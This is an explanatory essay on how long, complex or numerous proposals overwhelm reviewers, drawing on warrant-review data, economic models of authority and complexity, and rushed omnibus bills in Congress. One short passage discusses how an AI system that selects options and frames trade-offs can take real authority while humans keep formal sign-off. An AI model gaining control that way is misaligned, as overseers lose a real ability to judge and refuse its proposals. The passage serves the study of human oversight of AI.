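# Overwhelming reviewers with long, complex or numerous proposals

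## What a veto needs in order to work

Many decisions require one person or body to draft something and another to agree before it takes effect. Legislatures vote on bills that committees and ministries wrote, judges approve search warrants that police officers drafted, and journals accept or reject papers that outside researchers submit. The second party's power depends on being able to tell which drafts it should refuse. When the drafts are too long, complicated or numerous for that, it still has the right to refuse but little idea when to use it.

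The proposer drafts something that needs another's approval, and the reviewer is the person or body that must approve it before it takes effect or wins acceptance. A veto is the power to refuse a proposal but not to write a different one. For example, an American president who dislikes one clause of a bill can send the whole bill back but cannot rewrite the clause. Every reviewer has a review budget, meaning the hours of competent attention it can give to one proposal, or to all the proposals that arrive in a period. The economist Herbert Simon described why attention is scarce in a 1971 essay, writing that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2015).

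Once the budget runs out, the reviewer falls back on a default decision, either approving or refusing any proposal it has not examined. Which default makes sense depends largely on what the reviewer loses by refusing a proposal that should have passed, or by leaving nothing in its place. A judge who turns down a sound request to test a suspected drunk driver's blood may lose the evidence, because the body keeps breaking down the alcohol.

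Utah's electronic warrant system records when a judge opens a search warrant application and when the judge decides, so researchers can measure how long each review takes. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved over 93% at the first attempt and over 98% in the end. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, including the clicks and edits needed to issue the warrant. Among approved warrants, the length of the officer's sworn statement had almost no correlation with the time the judge spent on it (0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), although length had some effect after the researchers controlled for other factors. Allowing for length and complexity, the paper concludes that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the warrants they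 approved.

Judges took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to refuse and 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve. If they were working through a list of legal requirements, refusals should have been faster, because a judge can refuse after finding one element missing but has to find them all to approve. The researchers think judges open the file expecting to approve and slow down only if something looks wrong, which is close to approving by default.

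The Utah Judiciary rejects the study. In a statement in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that the researchers left known inaccuracies in their data uncorrected and that its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing an average with a median. A few very long reviews pull the average up, and the study's own average is about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. The researchers admit that nobody has a baseline for how long a judge should take. The lack of a link between a warrant's length and its review time is harder to dismiss, provided the timestamps are right.

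### Long texts, hard texts and many texts

Volume is how much there is to review, whether one long text or many short ones. Complexity is whatever makes a text of a given length take longer to understand, such as cross-references, exceptions and technical terms. Very roughly, the hours a reviewer needs equal the number of texts, times their average length in words, times the average time needed to understand each word. A large enough increase in any one of these can use up all the time available for review.

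Length is the easiest to measure. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At roughly 240 words a minute, a million words take about 69 hours, or nearly nine eight-hour days without a break. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need between about 56 and 95 hours. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer with ten hours would read 144,000 words, about a seventh of the text. These estimates assume a single pass through ordinary prose, with no time to follow cross-references into other statutes or reread confusing paragraphs.

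A short text can also be too hard to follow, and its page count doesn't measure this difficulty. Legal drafting often places one clause in the middle of another, as in "a person who, having received notice under section 4, fails without reasonable excuse to reply commits an offence". The reader has to hold "a person" in mind until the main verb, "commits". In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) counted these centre-embedded clauses in the United States Code, the compilation of federal law, and found several times as many per sentence as in academic writing, journalism or fiction. Their earlier experiments showed that these clauses make legal documents harder to process, even for lawyers.

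In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider distinguish overload within one document from accumulation across many. Their example is the American mortgage closing, where a borrower can in principle still refuse to sign. The federal consumer finance regulator redesigned its disclosure form, and the new version did well in the regulator's experiments. But a borrower at a real closing receives at least 50 forms, including the improved one, in a stack that can easily pass a hundred pages. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that nobody could read them all, even if the others were as good.

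Utah's judges had to review a growing number of short warrant applications. The median approved affidavit was only 979 words, about four minutes' reading at Brysbaert's average speed, but applications rose from roughly 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020. *Unwarranted Warrants?* suggests several causes, including that electronic filing had made it quicker and cheaper to apply. Electronic filing had not made the applications comparably easier to read.

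A proposer may deliberately add to any of these burdens, hoping to get something past the reviewer, though extra complexity helps a proposer only under certain conditions. Overload is also often unintentional. The stack of mortgage documents grew because separate statutes each required a warning about a different danger, and no single agency has the authority to reduce it. Other texts are long because the subject needs the space, many people each contributed a section, or a deadline left no time to cut.

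People also write difficult prose without meaning to confuse anyone. In one experiment by Martínez and colleagues, 200 people recruited online wrote either a law against some crime or a story about a person committing it. In another, 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's explanation of that law for foreign visitors. The laws were more convoluted than the other texts in both experiments, although the writers had no reviewer to mislead. The researchers did not find that adding conditions to an existing draft made it more convoluted, which had been a leading explanation for the style of laws. They think people use odd sentence structures to give a text authority, much as people use rhyme in magic spells.

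A page takes the same time to read whether or not its author hoped it would go unread, but the author's motive affects what the unread pages are likely to contain. Someone who overloads a reviewer on purpose will put the objectionable clause where it is hardest to find, while an honest drafter makes mistakes without trying to hide them. A reviewer who has not read the pages can't tell which kind of author wrote them.

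### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists have a model of how a person can keep the last word and still lose control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be bad enough that neither wants to pick blind. By studying them, the superior learns what they are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two want the same thing. Her expected payoff is then

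*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is what the studying costs her. The first term covers the cases in which she has done the work and chooses for herself. In the second she knows nothing, he knows something, and she approves what he suggests. Real authority has passed to him in those cases, though she can still overrule him whenever she likes.

Overload works by making it harder for the superior to study each proposal. When she has more subordinates, each additional hour of attention is harder to spare, so *E* falls for every one of them and more decisions move from the first term to the second. Deadlines have a similar effect. In a version of the model where the superior can start investigating only once a proposal arrives, she checks it less thoroughly when she has less time to decide. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners on a thesis jury, who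 usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished.

Adding reviewers may not help. If several reviewers share the gains from a good decision, each has less reason to read the proposal and more reason to hope that a colleague has read it. This free riding can outweigh the benefit of having more reviewers. But when the effort of study rises very steeply as each person does more, many reviewers who each do a little can together learn more than one reviewer working alone.

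Approving unread proposals can still be a sensible policy. If the subordinate knows more than his superior and wants roughly the same things, she does better to accept his suggestion than to do nothing or choose blindly. A subordinate who expects to be overruled also has little reason to investigate carefully, so he has more reason to do so when his superior is busy. In the model, this effect is so strong that the best-run firm always takes on more subordinates than the superior's attention alone would justify. She could promise not to interfere, but the promise is credible only if she is overloaded.

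A veto has value only if some proposals are worse than doing nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who becomes informed can substitute her own choice, but a reviewer with only a veto cannot. In the basic version, the subordinate's favourite project also never leaves the superior worse off than no project at all. Under that assumption, a veto would be useless even to a reviewer who read everything, because no proposal would be worth refusing.

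Suppose 90 of every 100 proposals are each worth 1 point to the reviewer and the other ten each do 5 points of harm. Reading them all and refusing the harmful ones yields 90 points. Approving everything unread yields 40 and refusing everything unread yields 0, so a reviewer with no time to read should approve everything, including the harmful proposals. If each harmful proposal does 10 points of harm instead, approving everything yields minus 10, so a reviewer with the same legal powers and no time to read should refuse everything.

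Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that when one of the candidate projects would hurt the superior, she can stay uninformed and still get some use out of her authority. She can withhold approval until the subordinate shows her verifiable information that rules out the harmful project, provided such information exists. The subordinate may not help voluntarily. Elsewhere in the model, if his aims differ enough from hers, he does better by keeping back anything that would make her own investigation easier.

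Recent writing on AI has taken up the distinction. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what people who approve an AI system's actions would need for their approval to offer much protection: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds the ability to request further checks. Most of these conditions concern reviewers' capacity to evaluate proposals. More reading time would not give reviewers a practical ability to refuse, because someone who understands a proposal perfectly may still approve it if rejection would leave nothing in its place.

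### Short of reading everything

A reviewer whose budget will not stretch to the whole text, or the whole pile, has several other courses open:

- It can sample, reading some passages or some proposals closely and judging the rest by them.
- It can rely on a summary from someone it trusts, such as its own staff or an outside specialist.
- It can divide the work, so that each member or assistant reads one part and reports to the others.
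- It can demand a shorter text, by setting a page limit or by telling the proposer to split the proposal up.
- It can refuse whatever it has not been able to examine, and bear the cost of refusal.

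## When extra complexity helps a proposer

Confusing the reviewer helps a proposer only if a confused reviewer tends to approve. A reviewer that refuses whatever it cannot follow gives proposers a reason to write clearly. Whether a reviewer should approve or refuse proposals it cannot follow depends on how many proposals are flawed, and on how much harm is done by approving a flawed proposal or refusing a sound one.

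In the earlier example, 10% of proposals are flawed, and the reviewer loses 5 points for a wrong approval and 1 for a wrong refusal. Approving every proposal unread loses an average of 0.5 points per proposal (0.1 × 5), while refusing every proposal unread loses 0.9 (0.9 × 1). Perfect reading would save at most 0.5 points per proposal, so if reading one takes 0.6 points' worth of time, the reviewer does better to approve it unread. If 30% are flawed, approving unread loses 1.5 points and refusing unread loses 0.7, so a reviewer who doesn't read does better to refuse. The two losses are equal when one proposal in six is flawed, and above that rate refusing unread is better than approving unread.

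If the loss from a wrong refusal rises to 10 and 30% of proposals are flawed, refusing unread has an average loss of 7, while approving unread still has an average loss of 1.5. The reviewer therefore approves unread again, and would do so until two-thirds of proposals were flawed. A legislature facing a budget deadline is in roughly this position. Patent examiners have a similar default because the law requires them to allow an application unless they can justify refusing it.

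Reading also becomes less worthwhile as flaws become rarer. If 1% of proposals are flawed, even perfect reading saves only 0.05 per proposal. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a similar problem in research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon: as an AI system makes fewer errors, an organisation has to pay people more to keep checking its work carefully.

These figures are illustrative and assume that the share of flawed proposals is fixed. Proposers who face a lenient reviewer may start sending worse work, as they do in the model in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023). A model in which quality does not change is easier to start with.

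### Why a good proposer might want a confused reviewer

Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, set out to explain a common complaint about certifiers such as credit rating agencies, that they deal with very complex material, examine it too little and approve too much of it. Their model runs in five steps:

1. The proposer learns whether its proposal is good or flawed. The reviewer knows only that a share *p* of proposals are good.
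2. The proposer chooses how complex to make the text, written κ. There is a natural level of complexity at which a good proposal is cheapest to describe. Writing something simpler or more complicated than that takes extra work.
3. The reviewer sees how complex the text is and decides how well to understand it, written ℓ. Understanding is costly, and each further bit of it costs more when κ is higher.
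4. The reviewer forms an impression of the proposal's quality, written σ. Better understanding makes the impression more reliable.
5. The reviewer approves if the impression is above some cutoff.

A right decision costs the reviewer nothing beyond the effort of understanding. Approving a flawed proposal costs it ω_v (v for validation) and refusing a good one costs it ω_r (r for rejection). The reviewer leans towards approval if

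(1 − *p*) × ω_v < *p* × ω_r

The left side is the average cost of approving everything unread, and the right side is the average cost of refusing everything unread. With the example's costs, if 10% of proposals are flawed, the inequality is 0.5 < 0.9, which is true. If 30% are flawed, it is 1.5 < 0.7, which is false, so the reviewer leans towards refusal. Perez-Richet and Prady call a reviewer for whom the inequality is true "biased towards validation", referring to the reviewer's costs and expectations rather than any prejudice.

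Perez-Richet and Prady also assume that a flawed proposer can match any level of complexity that a good one can. If flawed proposals differed in complexity, the reviewer would spot them and refuse them all, so flawed proposers copy whatever level good proposers use. Many levels could in principle become the common one, and they pick the level that good proposers like best, because flawed ones have to follow. But a good proposer would seem to gain from careful reading, so it is unclear why one would obstruct it.

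The answer lies in how the reviewer uses a weak impression. It approves when

*p* / (1 − *p*) × λ > ω_v / ω_r

where λ is how many times likelier that impression is to come from a good proposal than from a flawed one. With 10% flawed, this works out as λ above 5/9. In other words, the reviewer refuses only when its impression is at least 1.8 times likelier to come from a flawed proposal. Someone who barely understands a text seldom gets evidence that strong, so the reviewer seldom refuses. With 30% flawed, λ has to exceed about 2.1. This reviewer needs positive evidence before it will approve, and if it is confused it seldom gets any.

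In one version of the model, impressions follow two bell curves, with the curve for good proposals centred higher. The table applies that version to the example's costs and measures understanding as the distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations. A smaller number means a more confused reviewer.

| Understanding | Good proposals approved (10% flawed) | Flawed proposals approved (10% flawed) | Good proposals approved (30% flawed) | Flawed proposals approved (30% flawed) |
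|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 24% | 73% | 8% |
| 1 | 86% | 53% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 82% | 10% | 4% |

When the reviewer leans towards refusal, a good proposal's chance of acceptance drops from 96% to 10% as the reviewer understands less of it. Good proposers therefore never make a proposal more complex than its natural level, and they may put effort into making it simpler. If adding or removing complexity takes no effort, they choose the simplest text possible.

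When the reviewer leans towards approval, a good proposal's chances first fall and then recover as complexity rises. Misreadings hurt it at first, but eventually the reviewer trusts its own impressions so little that it approves nearly everything. The turning point is at √(−2 ln *r*), where *r* is the expected loss from approving unread divided by the expected loss from refusing unread. Here *r* is 0.5/0.9, so the turning point is about 1.08. At that level, a person guessing "good" or "flawed" from the impression would be right about 71% of the time. Perez-Richet and Prady show that if the reviewer could do no better than this even with maximum effort, and simplifying takes effort, proposals will be more complex than they naturally need to be, which they call complexity inflation. A good proposer has more to lose from confusion when the reviewer can read well, so leaning towards approval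 makes inflation possible but not certain.

Flawed proposals gain far more than good ones. In the 10% case, their approval rate rises from 3% to 82% as reviewers' understanding falls. The people who submit them get this benefit by copying proposers who had no flaws to hide.

In this model, extra complexity always leaves the reviewer worse off, but it can help or harm everyone else. A rating agency that loses little when investors lose a lot is already too willing to approve, and complexity makes it more so. If the public wanted approvals even more than the reviewer did, the extra leniency might be welcome. A proposer's good reputation raises *p*, which pushes the reviewer towards approval, much as a large loss from refusing would.

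### When the proposer also chooses quality

In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, the proposer chooses whether to make a good or bad proposal and whether to simplify or complicate it. The reviewer receives *w*(G) from approving a good proposal, *w*(B) from approving a bad one and *w*₀ from refusing, with *w*(G) > *w*₀ > *w*(B). The proposer receives *v*(G) or *v*(B) on approval and nothing on refusal, with *v*(B) > *v*(G), perhaps because good proposals cost more to produce.

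Complexity, written χ, is the chance that reading the proposal gives the wrong answer about its quality. It runs from 0, where reading settles the matter, to ½, where the reviewer might as well toss a coin. Some of it comes from the subject and some from the proposer, and the reviewer can see how hard the proposal is but not why. After reading, it approves if it believes the proposal is good with a probability of at least

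*T* = (*w*₀ − *w*(B)) / (*w*(G) − *w*(B))

*T* is the loss from a wrong approval divided by the sum of the losses from a wrong approval and a wrong rejection. In the example, *T* is 5/(5 + 1), or 5/6, the same switching point as before.

Suppose 10% of proposals are bad and complexity by itself reveals nothing about quality. If reading misleads the reviewer 30% of the time, the reviewer still does best to follow its reading, so a good proposal passes 70% of the time. If reading misleads it more than about 36% of the time, the reviewer is more than five-sixths sure that a proposal is good even after an unfavourable reading. That is enough for it to approve every proposal, so a good one always passes. An honest proposer can therefore gain by making the text harder to understand, because the reviewer might otherwise misread it and reject the proposal. Asriyan and colleagues give the example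 of a politician who already has the support to pass a tax reform and does not want voters to read the proposal and misunderstand it.

A sceptical reviewer will reject a bad proposal unless it reads the text and misunderstands it. The proposer may therefore simplify the proposal instead of adding complexity, hoping that the reviewer will happen to misread it.

How much a reviewer can learn from a proposal's complexity therefore depends on how much the reviewer initially trusts proposers. When trust is low, proposers simplify everything, and when it is high, they complicate everything, so complexity is a weak sign of quality in either case. At intermediate levels, they simplify good proposals and complicate bad ones, so a reviewer should treat a difficult text as a warning, though some subjects are difficult anyway. These patterns depend on reviewers sometimes misjudging even simplified proposals.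 If simplifying a proposal guaranteed that the reviewer would judge it correctly, proposers would make only good proposals and would simplify every one.

Proposers respond to how much the reviewer trusts them. If the reviewer expected every proposal to be good, it would approve them all, and proposers would then make only bad ones. If it expected nearly all of them to be bad, it would approve so few that proposers would do better with good ones, which are less profitable but more likely to pass. Provided that any proposals pass at all, the share of good ones settles where proposers expect the same profit from either kind.

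### Demand, alignment and competition

When demand for a proposal is stronger, or the reviewer's alternative to accepting it is worse, average quality falls and average complexity rises. The reviewer is easier to satisfy, so proposers make more bad proposals. Complexity rises because bad proposals, which are at least as likely as good ones to be complicated, make up a larger share of the total. Proposers are no more likely than before to complicate a good proposal or a bad one.

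The effect can be large. Suppose the share of flawed proposals has settled at 10% with the original costs, and the cost of a wrong refusal then rises from 1 to 10. *T* falls from five in six to one in three. In the model, the odds that a proposal is good fall in the same proportion as the odds form of *T*. Here both fall tenfold, so the odds that a proposal is good go from 9:1 to 0.9:1, and about 53% of proposals are now flawed. Approving unread still has a lower expected cost than refusing unread, by the same ratio as before. If the flawed share were fixed, a higher cost of wrong refusal would only make the reviewer more lenient, but here proposers offset that leniency by sending worse work.

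Asriyan and colleagues apply this to laws passed under time pressure, when keeping the existing law is harmful. Italy is a possible case. Gratton, Guiso and colleagues found in *From Weber to Kafka* (2021) that poor-quality legislation increased significantly there after political instability surged in the early 1990s. They argue that voters had less opportunity to learn which politicians were competent, so incompetent politicians copied competent ones by passing laws. Urgency could also have contributed, but the Italian record fits either explanation and can't show how much each contributed.

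When the interests of proposer and reviewer align more closely, proposals become both better and more complex, although quality can dip at some points. As *v*(G) moves closer to *v*(B), proposers make more good proposals, the reviewer trusts them more, and proposers have more reason to add complexity. Asriyan and colleagues cite research finding that brokers with a legal duty to serve their clients' interests recommend better products. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether those products were also more complex.

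A few proposers who always make good proposals don't raise average quality if the reviewer can't identify them. The reviewer becomes more trusting, and the other proposers take advantage by making bad proposals more often, which cancels the gain. Average quality rises only once the others are already making nothing but bad proposals.

In the model, competition raises quality and lowers complexity, because a reviewer loses less by refusing when it is more likely to meet another proposer. Older economic theories usually predict the opposite, because firms with many rivals gain from making their prices and products hard to compare. In *Strategic Complexity*, a discussion of an early version of the paper, Malenko (2018) adds that sellers might complicate their products just to stand out from rivals. He also points out that a seller with a good product could make it clear and charge more for it.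 The model has no prices, so it fits a politician seeking votes better than a bank selling investments.

### What the models leave out

Both models assume that reviewers draw the right conclusions from what they see. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), people often didn't. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, either as a single number or as up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver tried to guess the number accurately, while the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. Perfectly rational receivers would suspect anyone who sent a long sum, so only senders with the lowest number would have any reason to send one.

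Senders used more than five numbers in over half of their reports. Long sums helped senders whose number was low or middling, because receivers guessed too high, even in the second half of the rounds, after repeated feedback. About 13% of participants overestimated the typical number behind a complex report, and about 34% overestimated their own arithmetic. The receivers had nothing to approve or refuse, so the experiment doesn't test either model directly, but it suggests that complexity could work even on a reviewer that leans towards refusal, if the reviewer wrongly thinks it has understood the text.

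Perez-Richet and Prady also assume that the reviewer can observe how complex a text is. This fits page counts better than a short clause whose effect depends on another statute. If the reviewer can't observe complexity, flawed proposers no longer have to match good ones. When the reviewer leans towards approval, flawed proposers always make their texts more complex than is natural for them, while good proposers may complicate or simplify theirs. Malenko raised the reverse objection to the other model, noting that voters can see how many pages a bill has. He argued that a good proposer could stand out by being clear, since a bad one loses more from careful reading. Perez-Richet and Prady rule this out by assuming that flawed proposers are always able to copy good ones. A flawed proposer then sends the clear text too and hopes the reviewer misreads it, because any other text would reveal the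 flaw.

The models also cover only one proposal at a time, so they leave out volume spread over many short texts. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who have a fixed amount of attention for a growing pile of papers and can ignore, check or trust each one according to its author's record. Suppose a correct paper is worth 1 unit and an incorrect one does 5 units of harm. If checking a paper takes attention worth 0.4 units, readers trust authors who are wrong less than 8% of the time, ignore those who are wrong more than 60% of the time, and check everyone in between. If it takes 0.7 units, they check only authors who are wrong between 14% and 30% of the time. Above about 0.83 units, they check nobody and trust only authors who are wrong less than one time in six.

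In Kuhle's model, AI makes papers easier to write, so more papers compete for the same hours of attention. Each new paper leaves readers less time to check the others, even if no author makes a paper harder to read. Authors with good records gain the most, because readers stop checking their work.

Approved proposals can also add to the burden. Morelli and Foarta's *Equilibrium Reforms and Endogenous Complexity* models decision makers whose ability to judge a reform depends on the complexity of existing law, which depends on the reforms they approved before. A reviewer that approves a complicated proposal because the consequences of refusing would be too serious may therefore find the next one harder to judge, even if its author wrote it as plainly as possible.

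## Thousand-page bills in the US Congress

Each year Congress has to pass 12 appropriations bills, which authorise federal agencies to spend money. It rarely finishes them by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins, so it passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at about their existing budgets until a later date. As that date approaches, party leaders often combine the unfinished bills into an omnibus bill, which members pass or reject as a whole. Senior members of the House and Senate appropriations committees draft most of it with their staff, and party leaders settle the last disputes. Several hundred other members then review it, followed by the president.

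Leaders also attach unrelated measures that might never get a vote of their own. On 3 December 2026, eight days before funding was due to run out, Senate majority leader John Thune was preparing to combine a stopgap funding bill with the annual defence policy bill and perhaps a farm bill. He thought the defence bill could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on", according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). That day he started the Senate's procedure on a shell bill, a placeholder whose contents leaders replace once they have a deal. Senate rules impose waits between the steps before a final vote, and starting with a shell bill allows those waits to run while negotiators are still writing the actual text.

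### From first text to final vote

The latest omnibus to become law was the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026. Committee negotiators had worked on its last four bills for months before releasing the text early on Tuesday 20 January (Picon and Quiñones, *Appropriators release last batch of spending bills*, 2026). The existing stopgap funding ran out on 30 January. The four bills covered about $1.2 trillion, most of the spending that Congress decides each year (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Reaches Final Spending Bill Deal Before Deadline*, 2026). The House passed them on Thursday afternoon (Picon, *House passes final fiscal 2026 spending bills*, 2026), so members had about two and a half days to read the final text.

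House leaders did let members vote against one bill without voting against the others. They held a separate vote on the Homeland Security bill, which passed 220 to 207, while the other three passed together 341 to 88, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *House Passes H.R. 7148 and H.R. 7147, Completing FY26 Appropriations* (2026).

Senators then received all four bills in one package with two more that the House had passed a week earlier. Any change would send the package back to the House, which planned to be in recess the following week. According to a report carried by the news site ArcaMax, senators could accept a disputed repeal of their own provision on payouts, or strip it out and risk a partial shutdown.

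In the end the Senate sent the package back to the House, with two weeks of temporary money for Homeland Security in place of the full-year bill. Funding for part of the government lapsed on 31 January. On 3 February the House passed the revised version 217 to 214 and President Trump signed it that afternoon, according to NSDA's *TFG Special Report FY 2026 Appropriations* (2026), a bulletin for local government districts.

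For that last vote the House used a special rule, a resolution from its Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate on one measure. According to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *Senate amendment to H.R. 7148* (2026), the rule allowed one hour of debate and a single motion, to accept the Senate's version. It waived every procedural objection and treated the text as already read, so the clerk did not have to read it aloud. Members had submitted 53 amendments, and the committee admitted none. Legislators can normally propose changes to a bill, but under this rule ordinary members could only vote for or against the Senate's version. Many of the rejected amendments concerned immigration enforcement, a dispute members could know about without opening the bill.

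When Congress refuses an ordinary bill, existing law stays in force, but when it refuses a spending bill on the last day, agencies lose their authority to spend, so offices close and staff go unpaid. If Congress misses its deadline of 11 December 2026, agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year, as Trapnell noted in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). Congress could reduce this disruption by passing another short stopgap and reading the bill in the meantime. It also chooses when its stopgaps expire. In negotiations over the next one, the White House reportedly wanted 31 March, and some Democrats preferred February. A date just before a holiday or recess makes it personally harder for members to ask for more time.

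A president faces much the same choice. In March 2018, Trump signed an omnibus bill of more than 2,200 pages while complaining that nobody had read it, and said he would never sign another like it. In December 2020, he objected for several days to a bill more than twice as long, which combined annual spending with pandemic relief, and then signed it.

### Pages and hours

The table shows the time between the release of each of three omnibus bills and the first vote on it by a full chamber. The reading times assume 200 words a page and nonstop reading at 240 words a minute, which is close to Brysbaert's average for non-fiction.

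| Bill | Pages | Text released | First vote | Time available | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 2,232 | Wednesday evening | House, Thursday afternoon | About 17 hours | 31 hours |
| December 2020 | 5,593 | Monday afternoon | House, Monday night | About 7 hours | 78 hours |
| December 2022 | 4,155 | Early hours of Tuesday | Senate, Thursday afternoon | About 60 hours | 58 hours |

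To finish the 2020 bill before voting, a member had to read 13 pages a minute. A senator could barely have finished the 2022 bill in time, by reading from its release without sleeping. In both cases, the second chamber voted within about a day of the first.

These bills are long, but their page counts exaggerate their length. Drafts in Congress have wide margins and about 25 short, numbered lines to a page. The first two full pages of a November 2026 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), have about 180 and 205 words. A page of an ordinary book often has twice that. Opponents of a bill tend to quote the larger page count. Jones (2013) writes in *Don't Be Silly* that the 2010 health care law took up 906 pages in its official printing, and quotes a Republican congressman calling it 2,700 pages long. Much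 of the difference probably comes from the layout.

Staff who work on these bills every year can also skip a good deal, because many paragraphs repeat last year's wording with new sums of money, and much of the text has usually circulated for months as separate committee bills. A few specialists have therefore had parts of the text for longer than the hours between its release and the vote.

For everyone else, a page of legislation can take far longer to read than its word count suggests. The November 2026 draft pays for trade officials to travel abroad "without regard to section 40118 of title 49". A reader has to look up that section to learn that the draft exempts these officials from a rule that generally requires people travelling at government expense to use American airlines. Other provisions strike a date or a few words from an existing statute, and readers can't understand them without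 that statute's text.

The official record of the 2026 bill, govinfo's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), lists about 150 earlier public laws that the text cites. The oldest is from the 1940s, and the list includes the omnibus acts of 2018, 2020 and 2022. For one part of the final package, a member who read every word of the bill would still have missed some of Congress's instructions to agencies. In an explanatory statement for that part, also on govinfo, Congress told agencies to comply with language in an earlier House committee report as well, unless the statement said otherwise.

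### What legislators and their staff told Jones

Few people in legislatures claim to read everything. In 2009 the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones interviewed 49 people who worked in or reported on the US Congress, the UK Parliament and the Scottish Parliament. They included legislators, staff, officials who draft bills, and journalists. He chose these legislatures partly because they pass very different amounts of law. The Scottish Parliament passed about 10 to 20 acts a year, the UK Parliament 20 to 50, and Congress usually about 200 or more per session.

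He asked the legislators whether they had time to read all bills before voting on them, and asked the others whether legislators did. At Westminster 14 of 16 people said no, as did 9 of 14 in Scotland and 9 of 10 in Congress. A congresswoman told him that "most legislators rarely read the entirety of a bill". A chief of staff said that any member who claimed to read every bill before it reached the floor was lying. People also gave reasons other than lack of time. One journalist in Scotland thought reading was barely worthwhile once the whips, who enforce party discipline, had told members how to vote.

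Jones also asked whether most legislators fully understood the bills they voted on. At Westminster, half of the ten people he asked said they usually didn't, and three more said they did only sometimes. The answers were more favourable in Scotland, where several people credited the committees, although a Scottish bill drafter disagreed, saying of members that "the dangerous ones are the ones that think they do". The answers in Congress were somewhat more favourable than at Westminster.

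His sample is small. He interviewed 18 people about Congress, of whom only two were members and half were journalists. Members who lack the time to read *all* bills may also still read the important ones closely, as one of the two said he tried to do. Still, the answers hardly differed between a parliament that passed a dozen acts a year and one that passed hundreds, apart from a few more doubters in Scotland. Shortening omnibus bills would probably not be enough to get most members to read them.

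Jones thinks it is acceptable for members not to read every bill in full. Neither the US Constitution nor the rules of either chamber require them to. Members come to Congress as doctors, farmers, teachers or lawyers, and he thinks they do more good by concentrating on the subjects they know. Staff, party spokespeople and outside groups can tell them what matters in the rest. He expects that forcing everyone to read everything would make laws worse, because it would take specialists away from their own subjects.

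He also thinks complaints about length distract from arguments about content. Republicans attacked the 2010 health care bill for its size, and some later admitted they supported several of its main provisions. He would rather people asked where members get their voting advice and whether they should trust it.

Jones has good evidence that insiders see little wrong with voting on unread bills, but his interviews can't show whether the practice makes laws worse. Most of his argument concerns legislatures in general, where committees have had time to study a bill before other members rely on them. The argument is harder to apply to a bill that leaders release in the afternoon and put to a vote that night.

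### Leaders and the control of information

In *Legislating in the Dark* (2015), the political scientist James Curry examined where members of the House of Representatives get their advice. He interviewed members and aides, observed Congress from the inside, and analyzed legislation. Like Jones, he found that ordinary members lack the time and staff to study most bills and instead vote on cues from others, but he was much more worried than Jones about who supplies those cues.

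Party leaders and committee chairs have larger expert staffs than other members, and they know what is in a bill first because they control the drafting. Curry argues that they use this advantage deliberately. They can release a text late, change it shortly before the vote, or leave it in technical language that few members can follow. They then supply summaries and talking points that emphasise the popular parts and leave out others. Curry's best-known example is the 2009 economic stimulus bill. Members got the final version, more than 1,100 pages long, 13 hours before debate was due to begin.

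In Aghion and Tirole's terms, members keep formal authority over the bill while leaders gain much of the real authority. A leader doesn't have to persuade a member that a provision is good if the member never learns about it. The easiest thing for the member to do is vote with the party, which is what the leader wants.

It is difficult to measure how many votes this changes. Leaders hurry the bills they care about most and also press their members hardest on them, so party-line voting on a rushed bill could come from pressure, ignorance or agreement. Curry's interviews and observations are better evidence on this point than vote counts, because members and aides could describe what they knew when they had to decide. Leaders can also have honest reasons for haste, since a compromise between two parties may fail if every interest group has a week to attack the clause it most dislikes.

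### Relying on someone else's reading

A member who hasn't read a bill can still vote well if someone else has read it and would tell her about anything she'd object to. Suppose a bill contains ten provisions she would want to know about, spread evenly through the text. Her own aide shares her aims but has time to read only 30% of the pages, so he finds three of them. Her party leader's staff have read the whole bill, but the leader wants it to pass, so they also mention only three. Another day before the vote would help the aide find more, but it wouldn't make the leader's staff tell her more.

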